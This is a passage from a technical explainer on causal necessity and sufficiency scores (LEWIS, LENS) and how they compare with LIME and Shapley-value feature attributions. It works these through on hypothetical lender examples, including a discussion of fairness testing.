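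Data can sometimes show that monotonicity is false. Tian and Pearl proved that under monotonicity the actual rate of good outcomes must lie between the rate if everyone had $x'$ and the rate if everyone had $x$. The vaccine case fails this test, because 48% of people would escape the virus if nobody were vaccinated, but only 20% of people in the records did. The formula that assumes monotonicity would give a joint score of 5%, but the true score is at least 33%. Passing the test is weaker evidence. For the second lender, where chance determines who has a stable job, the test only checks that the job doesn't lower the approval rate on average.

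In the worst case, the formulas miss an attribute's influence altogether. Suppose a lender flips a fair coin for each applicant. On heads it approves the applicant only if they have a stable job, and on tails only if they don't (an exclusive-or rule). Half of each group gets a loan, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5 and all three formulas return 0. But changing an applicant's job status would reverse every decision, so necessity and sufficiency are both 1 by definition. The joint score is 0.5, because heads comes up half the time.

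A lender that ignored jobs and approved half of all applicants at random would have the same approval rates, but its correct score would be 0. No formula that uses only these rates can distinguish the two lenders. Tian and Pearl's bounds for the joint score run from 0 to 0.5, a range that includes both lenders' scores. An auditor who could rerun the classifier with the same coin flip could tell the lenders apart.

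LEWIS's formulas, like the excess risk ratio, still give valid lower limits when monotonicity fails, so they are more useful than this example suggests. If the adjustment for confounding is right and the sample is large, a necessity score of 0.625 means "at least 0.625", and a score of 0 means only that the data don't establish any influence. Rankings are less reliable, because an attribute with a larger lower limit doesn't necessarily have a larger true score. Mild violations of monotonicity did little harm in Galhotra and colleagues' own simulation.

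### If savings are partly random

The calculations so far assume that there is a definite answer to what each applicant would have saved without a stable job, even if nobody knows it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) drops this assumption. In its models, an outcome can remain random even after all its causes are fixed. An outcome keeps its actual value if a hypothetical change leaves its causes as they were. Otherwise, it is a fresh random draw from the probabilities that go with the new causes.

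Suppose savings work like this and depend only on the job and chance. For a successful applicant with a stable job and a good history, if we remove the job, savings are drawn again and have a 70% chance of being low. The necessity score is therefore a single number, 0.70, rather than a range. The sufficiency score is 0.80, the chance of high savings with a stable job, and the joint score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

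The figure differs from 0.625 because of what an approval implies about the applicant. In the lender's original equations, a hidden number determined each person's savings both with and without the job, so people who had high savings with the job were more likely than average to have had high savings without it. If savings are instead purely random, high savings with the job are no evidence of what a person would have saved without it. We can't tell from records of jobs and savings which description is right. Since saving habits tend to persist, 0.70 seems less believable here than it would for a lender that decided borderline cases at random.

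In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) take a similar approach. They assume that the values a variable would take under different settings of its causes are independent. This assumption gives a single value for necessity and for sufficiency, often from observational data alone. In the loan example, necessity is again 0.70, while the formula in the LEWIS paper, which also has Galhotra as first author, gives 0.625 for the same data. Galhotra and Halpern note that independence is inappropriate if an unobserved factor affects the variable under several settings, as a saving habit would.

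Once hidden factors are possible, randomness doesn't narrow the range by itself. Watson and Beckers proved that without further assumptions their models allow exactly the same combinations of outcomes as deterministic ones, so Tian and Pearl's bounds still apply. The advantage is that random models permit milder assumptions. One is stochastic monotonicity, which requires only that the favourable value never lowers anyone's *probability* of a good outcome. Applied to the applicants with good histories, their formulas give these results:

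| Assumption, in addition to no confounding | Necessity | Sufficiency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625–0.875 | 0.71–1 | 0.50–0.70 |
| Stochastic monotonicity | 0.625–0.775 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Monotonicity | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Savings random, with no hidden factor | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Even a range can settle a practical question. Watson and Beckers consider a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49%, and a doctor who will use it only if the probability of harm is below 14%. Tian and Pearl's bounds, computed from the trial data and additional records, allow a harm probability of up to 16%, so the doctor cannot decide. Assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers the maximum to 11.5%, so the doctor can use the treatment.

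Watson and Beckers propose two other assumptions. Under the margin condition, the probability of each outcome stays at least some distance from 0 and 1, whatever the hidden state. Soft exogeneity allows confounding but limits how far hidden factors can shift a person's chance of receiving the treatment.

They tested the margin condition on census data about education and income. They fitted a model in which age affected both, then hid age from the analysis. With the correct margin, about 0.12, the range for necessity shrank from 0.344 to 0.069, and the ranges for the other two scores also shrank by around 80%. They tested soft exogeneity on data from a trial that offered unemployed people in Michigan a job-search programme and measured symptoms of depression. The correct limit shrank those ranges by about 40%.

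Both tests gave the method a number that a real analyst would have to guess. Watson and Beckers warn that a wrong guess can produce a range that excludes the true score, and the error doesn't always show in the data. In the census example, the data were compatible with margins of up to about 0.16, well above the correct value. They also describe the correct margin as optimistic, because real confounding presumably involves more than a division into two age groups. They advise reporting how the range changes as the assumption varies.

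In random models, a score can also be positive when the attribute has no effect on the probability of the decision. If applicants have a 50% chance of a loan whatever their job, and the model treats the job as a cause of the decision, the joint score is 0.25, because changing the job leads to a fresh draw that will often differ from the old one. Watson and Beckers recognise that an ineffective treatment has a positive probability of harm in their models, and suggest using that probability as a baseline. Anyone who uses such scores to decide which attributes matter would need a similar baseline.

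### More than two values

With two outcomes, monotonicity leaves one unknown, which the data determine, but with three or more, the ways people could move between levels outnumber the equations, so the data no longer give a single answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects*, get a single answer by assuming that the treatment never lowers the outcome and raises it by at most one level. The lender with two interest rates meets this condition, because a stable job can improve an applicant's savings but not their credit history.

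Zhang and colleagues applied their method to data on a job-training programme, with incomes divided into zero, up to $2,650, and above $2,650. They estimated the probability that a participant in the top group would have earned less without the training. Without any assumption about the direction of the effect, this probability is between 0.17 and 0.88. Assuming monotonicity narrows this range to 0.17. But monotonicity doesn't determine which lower group the person would have been in, so the probability of having no income could be anything from 0 to 0.17. Only the one-level assumption fixes it, at 0. That assumption is hard to accept here, since someone who finds work could easily go from no income to more than $2,650.

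LEWIS uses a threshold for ordered outcomes. Monotonicity is enough to answer whether an applicant would have fallen below that threshold, but not how far below.

Attributes with many values cause a different problem. Galhotra and colleagues proved bounds that don't require monotonicity and that allow any number of attribute values, as long as the context contains nothing that the attribute affects. In their lower limit for necessity, the numerator is

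$$\Pr(o, x \mid k) + \Pr(o, x' \mid k) - \Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid k).$$

People with a third value of the attribute count towards the last term but not the first two. The more of them there are, the lower the limit, and it can easily drop to 0. So dividing income into many narrow bands makes the comparisons more specific, but we may then learn little from the bounds about any particular pair.

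A question about several values at once needs its own bounds. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) gives explicit formulas for any number of attribute values and outcomes, using both experimental and observational data. In one invented example, doctors want to know what share of patients would do well on one treatment for high blood pressure, badly on another and moderately on a third. An earlier method puts the share between 0.428 and 0.588, which leaves open whether it is a majority. The new formulas put it between 0.509 and 0.588, so it is. Shu and colleagues proved that their bounds are always valid, but they checked that the bounds are as narrow as possible only for attributes and outcomes with three or four values. They conjecture that this holds in general.

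### Savings in the context

LEWIS has a more serious problem even when monotonicity holds and nothing confounds the comparison. For a successful applicant with a stable job, high savings and a good credit history, the necessity score of the job is by definition still 0.625 when the context includes everything except the job. Approval already implies high savings and a good history, so including them in the context adds no information, and 62.5% of such people would have had low savings without the job.

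The estimation formula compares the applicant with people who have no stable job but do have high savings and a good history. All of them got loans, so the formula returns 0, which would mean that the job made no difference. These people are the wrong comparison because they managed to save without a stable job, and most applicants like this one would not have.

This is consistent with Galhotra and colleagues' proof, because the formula doesn't apply here. Savings are an effect of the job, so a context that contains them fails the backdoor criterion. But LEWIS defines a local score as one whose context contains all the other attributes, and for any attribute that affects another, such a context violates the condition under which the formula is valid. The LEWIS paper explicitly handles this conflict in its search for recourse by limiting the context to attributes that the proposed changes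 can't affect.

If the context includes every attribute and the classifier has no randomness, the formula gives the same result as editing one entry on the form and running the classifier again. This describes the attribute's direct effect well but leaves out its indirect influence. Galhotra and colleagues present capturing indirect influence as a major advantage of LEWIS over existing methods. For instance, they say one of their local rankings captures how age improves savings and credit history. The formula can capture this only if the context for age leaves those attributes out.

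Leaving out everything the attribute affects makes the formula valid again, but it also makes the score less personal. An applicant whose savings are far above the lender's threshold gets the same score for the job as one who barely reached it, although the first would be much less likely to lose the loan. The context also has to differ from one attribute to the next. For the job score it must exclude savings, while for the credit history score it can include them. The bars in a chart of one person's local scores may therefore describe different groups of people.

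Sparse data add to the uncertainty. The German credit dataset has 1,000 people and 20 attributes, so hardly anyone matches Maeve on all the other attributes. Galhotra and colleagues therefore fit a regression to the classifier's predictions, which estimates her probabilities partly from people who differ from her.

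## Feature relevance compared with LIME and SHAP

Whether a stable job is relevant to the second lender's decisions depends on what "relevant" means. The classifier doesn't receive it as an input, yet 48% of applicants with a stable job get a loan, compared with 18% of those without one. One more attribute helps to separate the meanings. Suppose the form also has a box for a gold card, which banks give to everyone with high savings and to nobody else, and the classifier doesn't use this box.

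An attribute can be relevant in at least four senses:

- The model uses it. Changing that entry on the form, and nothing else, can change the decision. This is true only of savings and credit history.
- It predicts the decision. Someone who knows it can guess the decision better. This is true of savings, history, the job and the card.
- It causes the decision. Changing it in real life would change the decision for some applicants. This is true of savings, history and the job, but not of the card, because handing out gold cards wouldn't raise anyone's savings.
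- It is decisive for a particular applicant, who would have received the other decision with a different value. Credit history is decisive for a refused applicant with high savings, but not for one with low savings.

Much of the disagreement between LEWIS and its rivals comes from measuring different things on this list.

### LIME's local model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME's simple model to match the classifier only near the case being explained. The altered copies differ from the case in simple components, such as whether a word is present in a text, and copies that resemble the original get more weight. LIME chooses the model with this formula:

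$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, usually linear ones. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the copies, $\pi_x$ weights the copies by their closeness to the case $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting how many features $g$ can use. The explanation is the set of coefficients of the selected model.

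For the second lender, suppose LIME makes one copy of the applicant for each of the four combinations of savings and history, and multiplies a copy's weight by $w$ for every entry that differs from the original. For an approved applicant, the best-fitting linear model gives savings and history a coefficient of $1/(1+w)$ each. This is 0.5 when all copies count equally ($w = 1$) and approaches 1 as the weight of the changed copies shrinks ($w \to 0$).

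The choice of $w$ matters more for a refused applicant who has low savings and a bad history. The coefficient for improving either one is $w/(1+w)$, which ranges from almost 0 with a narrow neighbourhood to 0.5 with a wide one. A coefficient near 0 is correct here, because neither improvement would help by itself. But nothing about the applicant determines the width, so somebody has to choose it.

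Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. In the lender's example, the linear model with equal weights gives the approved applicant a score of 0.75, although the classifier's output is 1.

### Shapley values for a loan

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, makes the contributions add up exactly. The rule it borrows from game theory, the Shapley value, divides a team's earnings among players who join one at a time. Each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the earnings are the gap between this case's output and the average. With $n$ features in a set $N$, feature $i$ receives

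$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The value function $v(S)$ is the classifier's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The classifier needs a value for every feature, so the standard method draws the missing values at random from other applicants, without regard to the known values. Shapley values computed this way are called marginal Shapley values.

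The second lender approves 33% of all applicants, so $v(\emptyset) = 0.33$. For an approved applicant, knowing only that savings are high gives 0.60, the share of people with good histories. Knowing only that the history is good gives 0.55, the share with high savings. Knowing both gives 1. Savings therefore add 0.27 if they join first and 0.45 if they join second, an average of 0.36. History adds 0.22 or 0.40, an average of 0.31. The same calculation works for the other applicants:

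| Savings and history | Value for savings | Value for history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, good | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| High, bad | 0.135 | −0.465 | −0.33 |
| Low, good | −0.44 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| Low, bad | −0.165 | −0.165 | −0.33 |

Higher savings would not have improved the chance of a loan for the applicant in the bottom row, because the bad history would still have led to a refusal. The applicant could easily conclude otherwise from the two negative numbers. A Shapley value compares the applicant with the average applicant, who has a 33% chance, and learning of either the low savings or the bad history is enough to bring that chance down to 0. In Lipton's terms, the foil is the average output, whereas LEWIS compares the applicant with the same person under a different attribute value.

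LEWIS's single-attribute scores aren't much help to this applicant either, since the local sufficiency of each change is 0. The responsibility score, described in Bertossi's *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was designed for such cases. In its basic form, an entry's score is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other entries that have to change before that entry becomes decisive. Low savings become decisive once the history is good, so they get a responsibility of 1/2, and so does the bad history. In the "low, good" row, savings get 1 and history gets 0.

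The job gets a marginal Shapley value of 0 in every row because the classifier doesn't use it, but its necessity score is 0.625. The two numbers are compatible but on different scales. Shapley values are shares of a fixed total, so one feature's value can rise only if others fall. LEWIS's scores can overlap. For approved applicants with stable jobs, savings and history both have a necessity of 1, and the job's 0.625 overlaps with the score for savings because losing the job would affect the decision only by lowering savings.

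Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that add up feature contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable. One is that the total matches the model's output exactly. Another is that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's value doesn't fall. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the perturbed copies are given particular weights instead of being weighted by closeness to the input. This speeds up estimation, which is useful because 20 features have more than a million subsets. But the proof assumes a value function has already been chosen, and most of the dispute about SHAP concerns how that function should fill in the features missing from a subset.

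### Explaining the model or the world

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by filling in absent entries from people who share the known ones. They introduced independent draws as an approximation to simplify the calculation. The two methods give different results when features are related. If we add the gold card to the approved applicant's features and use the original definition, savings get 0.165, the card gets 0.165 and history gets 0.34. The classifier doesn't use the card, but the card indicates whether savings are high, so these *conditional* Shapley values split the credit equally between savings and the card.

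Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP's approximation is right and its definition is wrong. Their example, like the gold card, has two features that always agree and a model that uses only one of them. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Explaining the algorithm means working out what happens when those numbers change. Changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so the independent draws are the correct causal calculation, and they don't require knowing how savings, jobs and gold cards are related in the world.

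This argument is strong if the purpose is to find out what a model is doing. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that distinguished writing about Christianity from writing about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in message headers and had no connection with either subject. A developer needs to know this, and a method that spread the credit over related words could obscure it.

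Galhotra and colleagues want to expose the influence of variables that an algorithm doesn't use as inputs. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online shop that adjusted its prices based on how close customers lived to competitors' stores. The algorithm didn't use income, but people with lower incomes tended to live further from these stores and so paid more. The marginal Shapley value for income would be 0. This value describes the algorithm correctly but would mislead someone who wants to know whether the pricing disadvantages poorer customers.

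*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this disagreement the "indirect influence debate" and points out drawbacks on both sides. Conditional values require an additional model of how the features are related, while marginal values require running the classifier on combinations of feature values that don't occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) notes that in census data, independent draws can produce a person who has never married and is also a husband. A classifier's output for such a person may be arbitrary, because the training data included no one similar.

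Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the application. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value. They then replaced the features with their averages one at a time, starting with the top-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising, since the test changes each feature without adjusting the others, which is the kind of change that marginal values describe. The test doesn't show which ranking would be more useful to applicants who change their actual circumstances, because those changes would affect other features too.

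Their second experiment favoured conditional values. They simulated patients' responses to a drug, using 40 of 1,000 genes as the true causes, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a group of related ones. Conditional values spread the credit across the group, and their ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The goal here was to understand the biology, and the model was only a means of studying it.

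Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional values to detect bias, since they can reveal that a model depends implicitly on an attribute its designers left out. This could help an auditor find attributes to investigate, but conditional values can't distinguish the job from the gold card, because both predict savings even though only the job affects them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two calculations as controversial.

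Galhotra and colleagues' criticism that SHAP measures correlation therefore applies to conditional SHAP values but not to marginal ones. It also applies to LEWIS's fallback formulas, which give the gold card the same scores as savings, a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.60, although both of the card's scores are 0 by definition. LEWIS relies on the causal diagram to distinguish causes from mere predictors, so errors in the diagram can make that distinction wrong.

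### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

If the diagram does the work, it should be possible to put it into a Shapley value, and Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, did so. Their value function is the average output after an intervention on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

The symbol $do$ marks the intervention. If we give everyone a stable job, 80% of people have high savings and the approval rate rises from 33% to 48%, so the job earns credit when it joins before savings. When it joins after savings, it adds nothing. These are the results for an approved applicant with a stable job, leaving out the gold card and rounding to two decimal places:

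| Type of Shapley value | Savings | History | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Causal | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Asymmetric values use only the orders in which causes join before their effects. The job then always joins before savings and gets all the credit for its influence on savings. Ordinary causal values average over every order, so savings keep part of this credit. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice may depend on context. They cite evidence that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which fits the ordinary version, and that people tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events, which fits the asymmetric one.

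Causal Shapley values also separate each feature's contribution into a direct part, which comes from the feature's own input to the model, and an indirect part, which comes from the changes it causes in other features. The job's contribution is entirely indirect. Marginal Shapley values can include only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues show what this omits using a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature. For two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter, marginal values give the same explanation. Causal values reflect that 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter by also attributing part of the prediction to the season.

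Frye and colleagues had proposed asymmetric values a year earlier, but they filled in absent features by conditioning instead of intervening. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicted marital status, occupation and working hours. Their version needs only a rough idea of which features come first. But if a hidden factor makes two features vary together, it can give a nonzero value to a feature that has no effect on the output.

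Restricting the orders also makes asymmetric Shapley values sensitive to the order the user specifies. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user says that the first input comes before the second, even though the first has no effect on the second, the values change to 0 and 1/2.

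To use these methods in the software package *shapr* (2025), users must supply at least a partial causal order, grouping features whose order they don't know. For causal Shapley values, they must also say whether a hidden common cause affects each group. Users don't have to assume monotonicity, because causal Shapley values compare averages over the population, while LEWIS compares two decisions about the same person. Causal Shapley values are therefore easier to estimate, but they can't be used to calculate how many approved applicants would have been refused loans without a stable job.

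The job and the gold card together reveal which sense of relevance each method measures:

| Method | Credits the job | Credits the card | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | No | Use by the model near this case |
| Marginal Shapley values | No | No | Use by the model, relative to the average |
| Conditional Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Prediction |
| Causal Shapley values | Yes | No | Average causal effect |
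| LEWIS with a correct diagram | Yes | No | How often a change would be decisive |
| LEWIS without a diagram | Yes | Yes | Prediction |

### Does a zero score mean no influence?

Galhotra and colleagues say that the joint score is non-zero if and only if the attribute causally influences the algorithm's decisions, but they prove a weaker result. Their Proposition 4.4 establishes that all three of their scores are 0 for attributes with no causal path to the decision, such as the gold card. In the other direction, their bounds imply that the joint score is at least as large as the increase in the approval rate that the favourable value would cause, so the score is positive if there is such an increase.

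These results leave a gap because, as with the exclusive-or rule, an attribute can affect decisions without changing the approval rate. This also happens at a third lender, which checks only savings if the applicant is an employee and only credit history if the applicant is self-employed. Half of the applicants are employees, half have high savings and half have good histories, independently of one another. The lender therefore approves half of the employees and half of the self-employed. But the quarter of applicants with high savings and a bad history would get a loan only as employees, and the quarter with low savings and a good history would get one only if self-employed. Being an employee therefore has a joint score of 0.25, although its average effect is 0.

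The opposite case is also possible. If a stable job raised savings slightly, but never by enough to cross the lender's threshold, there would be a causal path from the job to the decision and the joint score would be 0. So the truth of the claim depends on what "influences" means:

| Meaning of "influences" | Guarantees a positive joint score | Follows from a positive joint score |
|---|---|---|
| There is a causal path to the decision | No | Yes |
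| The favourable value raises the approval rate | Yes | No |
| The favourable value would win approval for some applicants | Yes | Yes |

The claim is correct in the last row, but there it only restates the score's definition. In practice, LEWIS's formula for the joint score would give 0 for the third lender, because it returns only the average effect.

### Zero scores and fairness

Counterfactual fairness requires, roughly, that a person would have received the same decision if a protected attribute such as sex had been different. Galhotra and colleagues propose using their scores to test for this, and say that an algorithm is counterfactually fair if the attribute's necessity and sufficiency scores are both 0. This is a better test than a marginal Shapley value, which is 0 for any model that doesn't take sex as an input, even if the model relies heavily on proxies for it.

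But the scores count only the people whom the favourable value would help. If an auditor enters "man" as the favourable value, and the lender refuses some men whom it would have approved as women but never the reverse, both scores are 0 even though those men have a legitimate complaint. The auditor should therefore compute the scores in both directions. An estimated score of 0 also doesn't guarantee that the true score is 0. If sex decided which test an applicant faced, as employment does at the third lender, LEWIS's formulas would return 0 even though the decisions for half of the applicants depended on sex. And if the context contains occupation or income, the formulas leave out any influence that sex has through those variables.

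A score of 0 may also be too strict a standard, because it forbids every route from sex to the decision, including routes that many people would accept. Frye and colleagues instead use a criterion called unresolved discrimination, which allows a sensitive attribute to affect the output through specified "resolving" variables. They test for it with asymmetric Shapley values, using a variant of the order in which effects join before causes. If the resolving variables join first, sex gets credit only for what it adds once they are known. Someone still has to make the moral judgment about which variables make a difference in treatment acceptable.

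### Relevance in logic

Relevance also has a logical definition that doesn't use averages. Bertossi describes a sufficient explanation as a set of facts about the case, preferably minimal, that entails the classifier's output. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such minimal set. For a refused applicant with low savings and a good credit history, the low savings guarantee refusal whatever else is on the form, so credit history is irrelevant to this refusal.

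By this standard, marginal Shapley values can credit irrelevant features and miss relevant ones. They give this applicant's irrelevant credit history a value of 0.11. The opposite error occurs when an employee with high savings and a good history applies to the third lender, which checks employment first. Being an employee and having high savings together guarantee approval, and neither does so alone, so employment is relevant. But its Shapley value is exactly 0, because adding it to savings raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, adding it to history lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.5, and these contributions cancel. Savings get 0.375 and history gets 0.125. A Shapley value of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the lender disregards the feature.

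SHAP's value of 0.11 can be defended as a correct answer to a different question. When we don't yet know the applicant's savings, someone with a good history has a 55% chance of a loan, compared with 33% for the average applicant. But this doesn't justify using SHAP values to decide which features a decision depended on.

Another reply keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant, savings now get 1 and history gets 0. For the employee, savings get two thirds, and employment and history get one sixth each. Adding a feature cannot undo a guarantee, so there are no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones, and a feature gets 0 only if it is irrelevant. The objection therefore applies to the averages in SHAP's value function, not to Shapley's rule for dividing credit.

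The logical definition also has weaknesses. A guarantee has to cover every possible form, including ones that nobody would submit, and a feature that matters on one form in a million counts as relevant. Galhotra and colleagues object that logic-based methods ignore the causal relationships between attributes, take too long to compute for a true black box, and can't handle classifiers that involve randomness. A stable job isn't an input, so it would be irrelevant by this definition, as it is for marginal SHAP. Computation is a problem for SHAP too. Bertossi reports that calculating exact SHAP scores is intractable even for some very simple logical formulas, though not for decision trees. The LENS system avoids the need for a strict guarantee by looking for sets of features that produce the decision with at least a chosen probability.

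## Other definitions of necessity and sufficiency

LENS scores necessity and sufficiency too, but by how well a set of features predicts a decision. LEWIS scores them by how often a change would reverse one. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the scores of a factor $c$ for an outcome $y$ as

$$\text{LENS sufficiency} = \Pr(y \mid c), \qquad \text{LENS necessity} = \Pr(c \mid y).$$

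A factor is any condition that a case can meet, such as "has a stable job" or "has high savings and a good history". Watson and colleagues compare sufficiency to precision and necessity to recall, two standard measures of a classifier's accuracy. If we predicted a loan for everyone who meets the condition, sufficiency would be the share of our predictions that came true, and necessity would be the share of all loans that we had predicted.

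At the second lender, 240 of the 500 applicants with a stable job get a loan, so the job's sufficiency is 0.48. Of the 330 people who get loans, 240 have a stable job, so the job's necessity is 0.727. For the same applicants, LEWIS gives a sufficiency of 0.366 and a necessity of 0.625.

The sufficiency scores differ because some people would have got a loan anyway. Among the 500 applicants with stable jobs, 90 would have got a loan without the job. LENS counts these 90 as successes for the job, but LEWIS excludes them because its score covers only people whom the lender would refuse if they had no stable job. Removing the 90 from the numerator and denominator changes LENS's 240/500 to LEWIS's 150/410, or 0.366.

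LENS's necessity score is the proportion of loan recipients who have a stable job. LEWIS's is the proportion of loan recipients with a stable job who would not have got the loan without it. LENS's score therefore depends on how common stable jobs are. If 90% of applicants had one, it would rise to 0.96, while LEWIS's would stay at 0.625.

A LENS score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose 90% of applicants own a mobile phone, and phone ownership is unrelated to savings or credit. LENS then gives owning a phone a necessity of 0.90, the share of applicants who own one, and a sufficiency of 0.33, the lender's approval rate. LEWIS gives it 0 for both. The two systems agree about high savings (a sufficiency of 0.60 and a necessity of 1) because nobody with low savings gets a loan, so there are no approvals in that group to subtract.

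### Is the non-causal version misleading?

In logic, a stable job is necessary for a loan if everyone with a loan has a stable job or, equivalently, if nobody without a stable job gets a loan. The two conditions are no longer equivalent once we replace "everyone" and "nobody" with percentages. At the second lender, 72.7% of successful applicants have a stable job, but the lender refuses 82% of applicants without one. LENS uses the first figure as the necessity of the job. It can also produce the second, as the sufficiency of *not* having a stable job for a refusal.

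Pearl's necessity score is a causal quantity related to the second figure. Watson and colleagues prove that both of Pearl's scores are LENS sufficiency scores for specially constructed populations. For necessity, if we take the approved applicants with stable jobs and remove their jobs in the causal model, the lender refuses 62.5% of them. For sufficiency, if we take the refused applicants without stable jobs and give them one, the lender approves 36.6%. Watson and colleagues rightly conclude that their framework is more expressive than Pearl's, which has no counterpart to Pr(factor | outcome), but constructing these populations requires all the causal knowledge that Pearl's scores do.

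Watson and colleagues also object that the LEWIS paper makes a normative judgment, inconsistent with many common uses of the words, when it calls non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading". They have a point, because a regulator might well want to know that 72.7% of the second lender's loans go to people with stable jobs. The figure is misleading only if someone takes it as a forecast of what would happen to people who lost their jobs. The gold card shows how wrong such a forecast can be, since LENS gives the card the same scores as savings if it samples from the lender's records. But Watson and colleagues also write that "causal relationships between predictors cannot be ignored" by a user who is planning real interventions, so the two groups disagree less than the exchange suggests.

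### Searching for sufficient sets

LENS takes a classifier, a source of cases to sample from, a list of candidate factors, an order of preference among them (such as fewer features first) and a sufficiency threshold set by the user. It checks the factors from most to least preferred and keeps each one that reaches the threshold, unless a preferred version of it already does. It then reports the cumulative necessity, the share of cases with the outcome that meet at least one of the kept factors. Causal knowledge is optional and can be included through the choice of cases to sample.

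Suppose we use LENS to explain the second lender's refusals, with a threshold of 0.9. It keeps low savings and a bad credit history, because each guarantees a refusal. Low savings cover 67% of refusals, a bad history covers 60%, and together they cover all of them. If we lower the threshold to 0.8 and include the job among the candidates, LENS also keeps the lack of a stable job, at 0.82, even though the lender never sees it.

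LENS works well for the applicant with both low savings and a bad history, for whom every single-attribute score in LEWIS is 0. Inserting this applicant's entries into other people's sampled forms shows that either low savings or a bad history is enough for a refusal. Inserting entries from approved applicants into this applicant's form shows that the refusal is reversed only if both entries change.

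Watson and colleagues also prove that SHAP's value function is a LENS sufficiency score. For example, high savings alone have a value of 0.60, which is the probability of approval when savings stay high and the other features' values are drawn from other applicants. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution to the sufficiency of the sets it is added to. For the third lender's employee, employment's average contribution was exactly 0. With a threshold of 0.9, LENS instead returns two sets for this employee: employment with high savings, and high savings with a good history.

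The search has to go through every subset of features, which is often impractical. Watson and colleagues regard this as an advantage because people struggle to follow long explanations anyway. They suggest grouping raw inputs into a few meaningful components, as they did in reducing emails to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. This suits emails, but the 20 fields on the German credit form already mean something to the applicant, and grouping them would lose detail.

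### Counting counterfactual examples

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measure necessity and sufficiency with a program that generates counterfactual examples, meaning altered copies of a form that receive the other decision. To measure a feature's necessity, they let the program change only that feature, and divide the number of valid examples it finds by the number they requested. To measure sufficiency, they freeze the feature and let everything else vary. The score is

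$$\text{Sufficiency} = \text{success rate with all features free} - \text{success rate with this feature frozen}.$$

If holding a feature fixed makes the decision much harder to reverse, the feature contributed a lot to the decision. The method only requires running the classifier, but it assumes that each feature can change without affecting the others. Under this assumption, job scores 0 on both measures for the second lender, because the classifier doesn't use it.

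For features that the classifier uses, the necessity count can match LEWIS. Suppose we request one example per applicant. Changing only savings reverses the decision for all 330 approved applicants, so the count is 1. Among the 450 applicants with low savings, it reverses the decision for the 270 with a good history, so the count is 0.60. This equals the *sufficiency* of high savings in LEWIS. The names differ because Mothilal and colleagues always explain the decision actually made, so they describe low savings as necessary for the refusal. In LEWIS, the effect is always approval, so high savings are described as sufficient for approval.

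The sufficiency counts are very different. If we freeze an approved applicant's savings at "high", the program can still produce a refusal every time by making the credit history bad. Its success rate is 100% whether or not savings are frozen, so high savings get a sufficiency of 0, compared with 0.60 under both LENS and LEWIS. The program searches for any change that works, so a single bad combination of values counts fully against a feature, however few applicants have that combination. The count is therefore closer to a test for a logical guarantee than to a probability.

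The necessity count also depends on how many examples the user requests, because it includes only distinct ones. A feature with two values can supply at most one alternative, so its necessity cannot exceed 0.25 when the user requests four examples per applicant. A feature with many values, such as income, could still reach 1.

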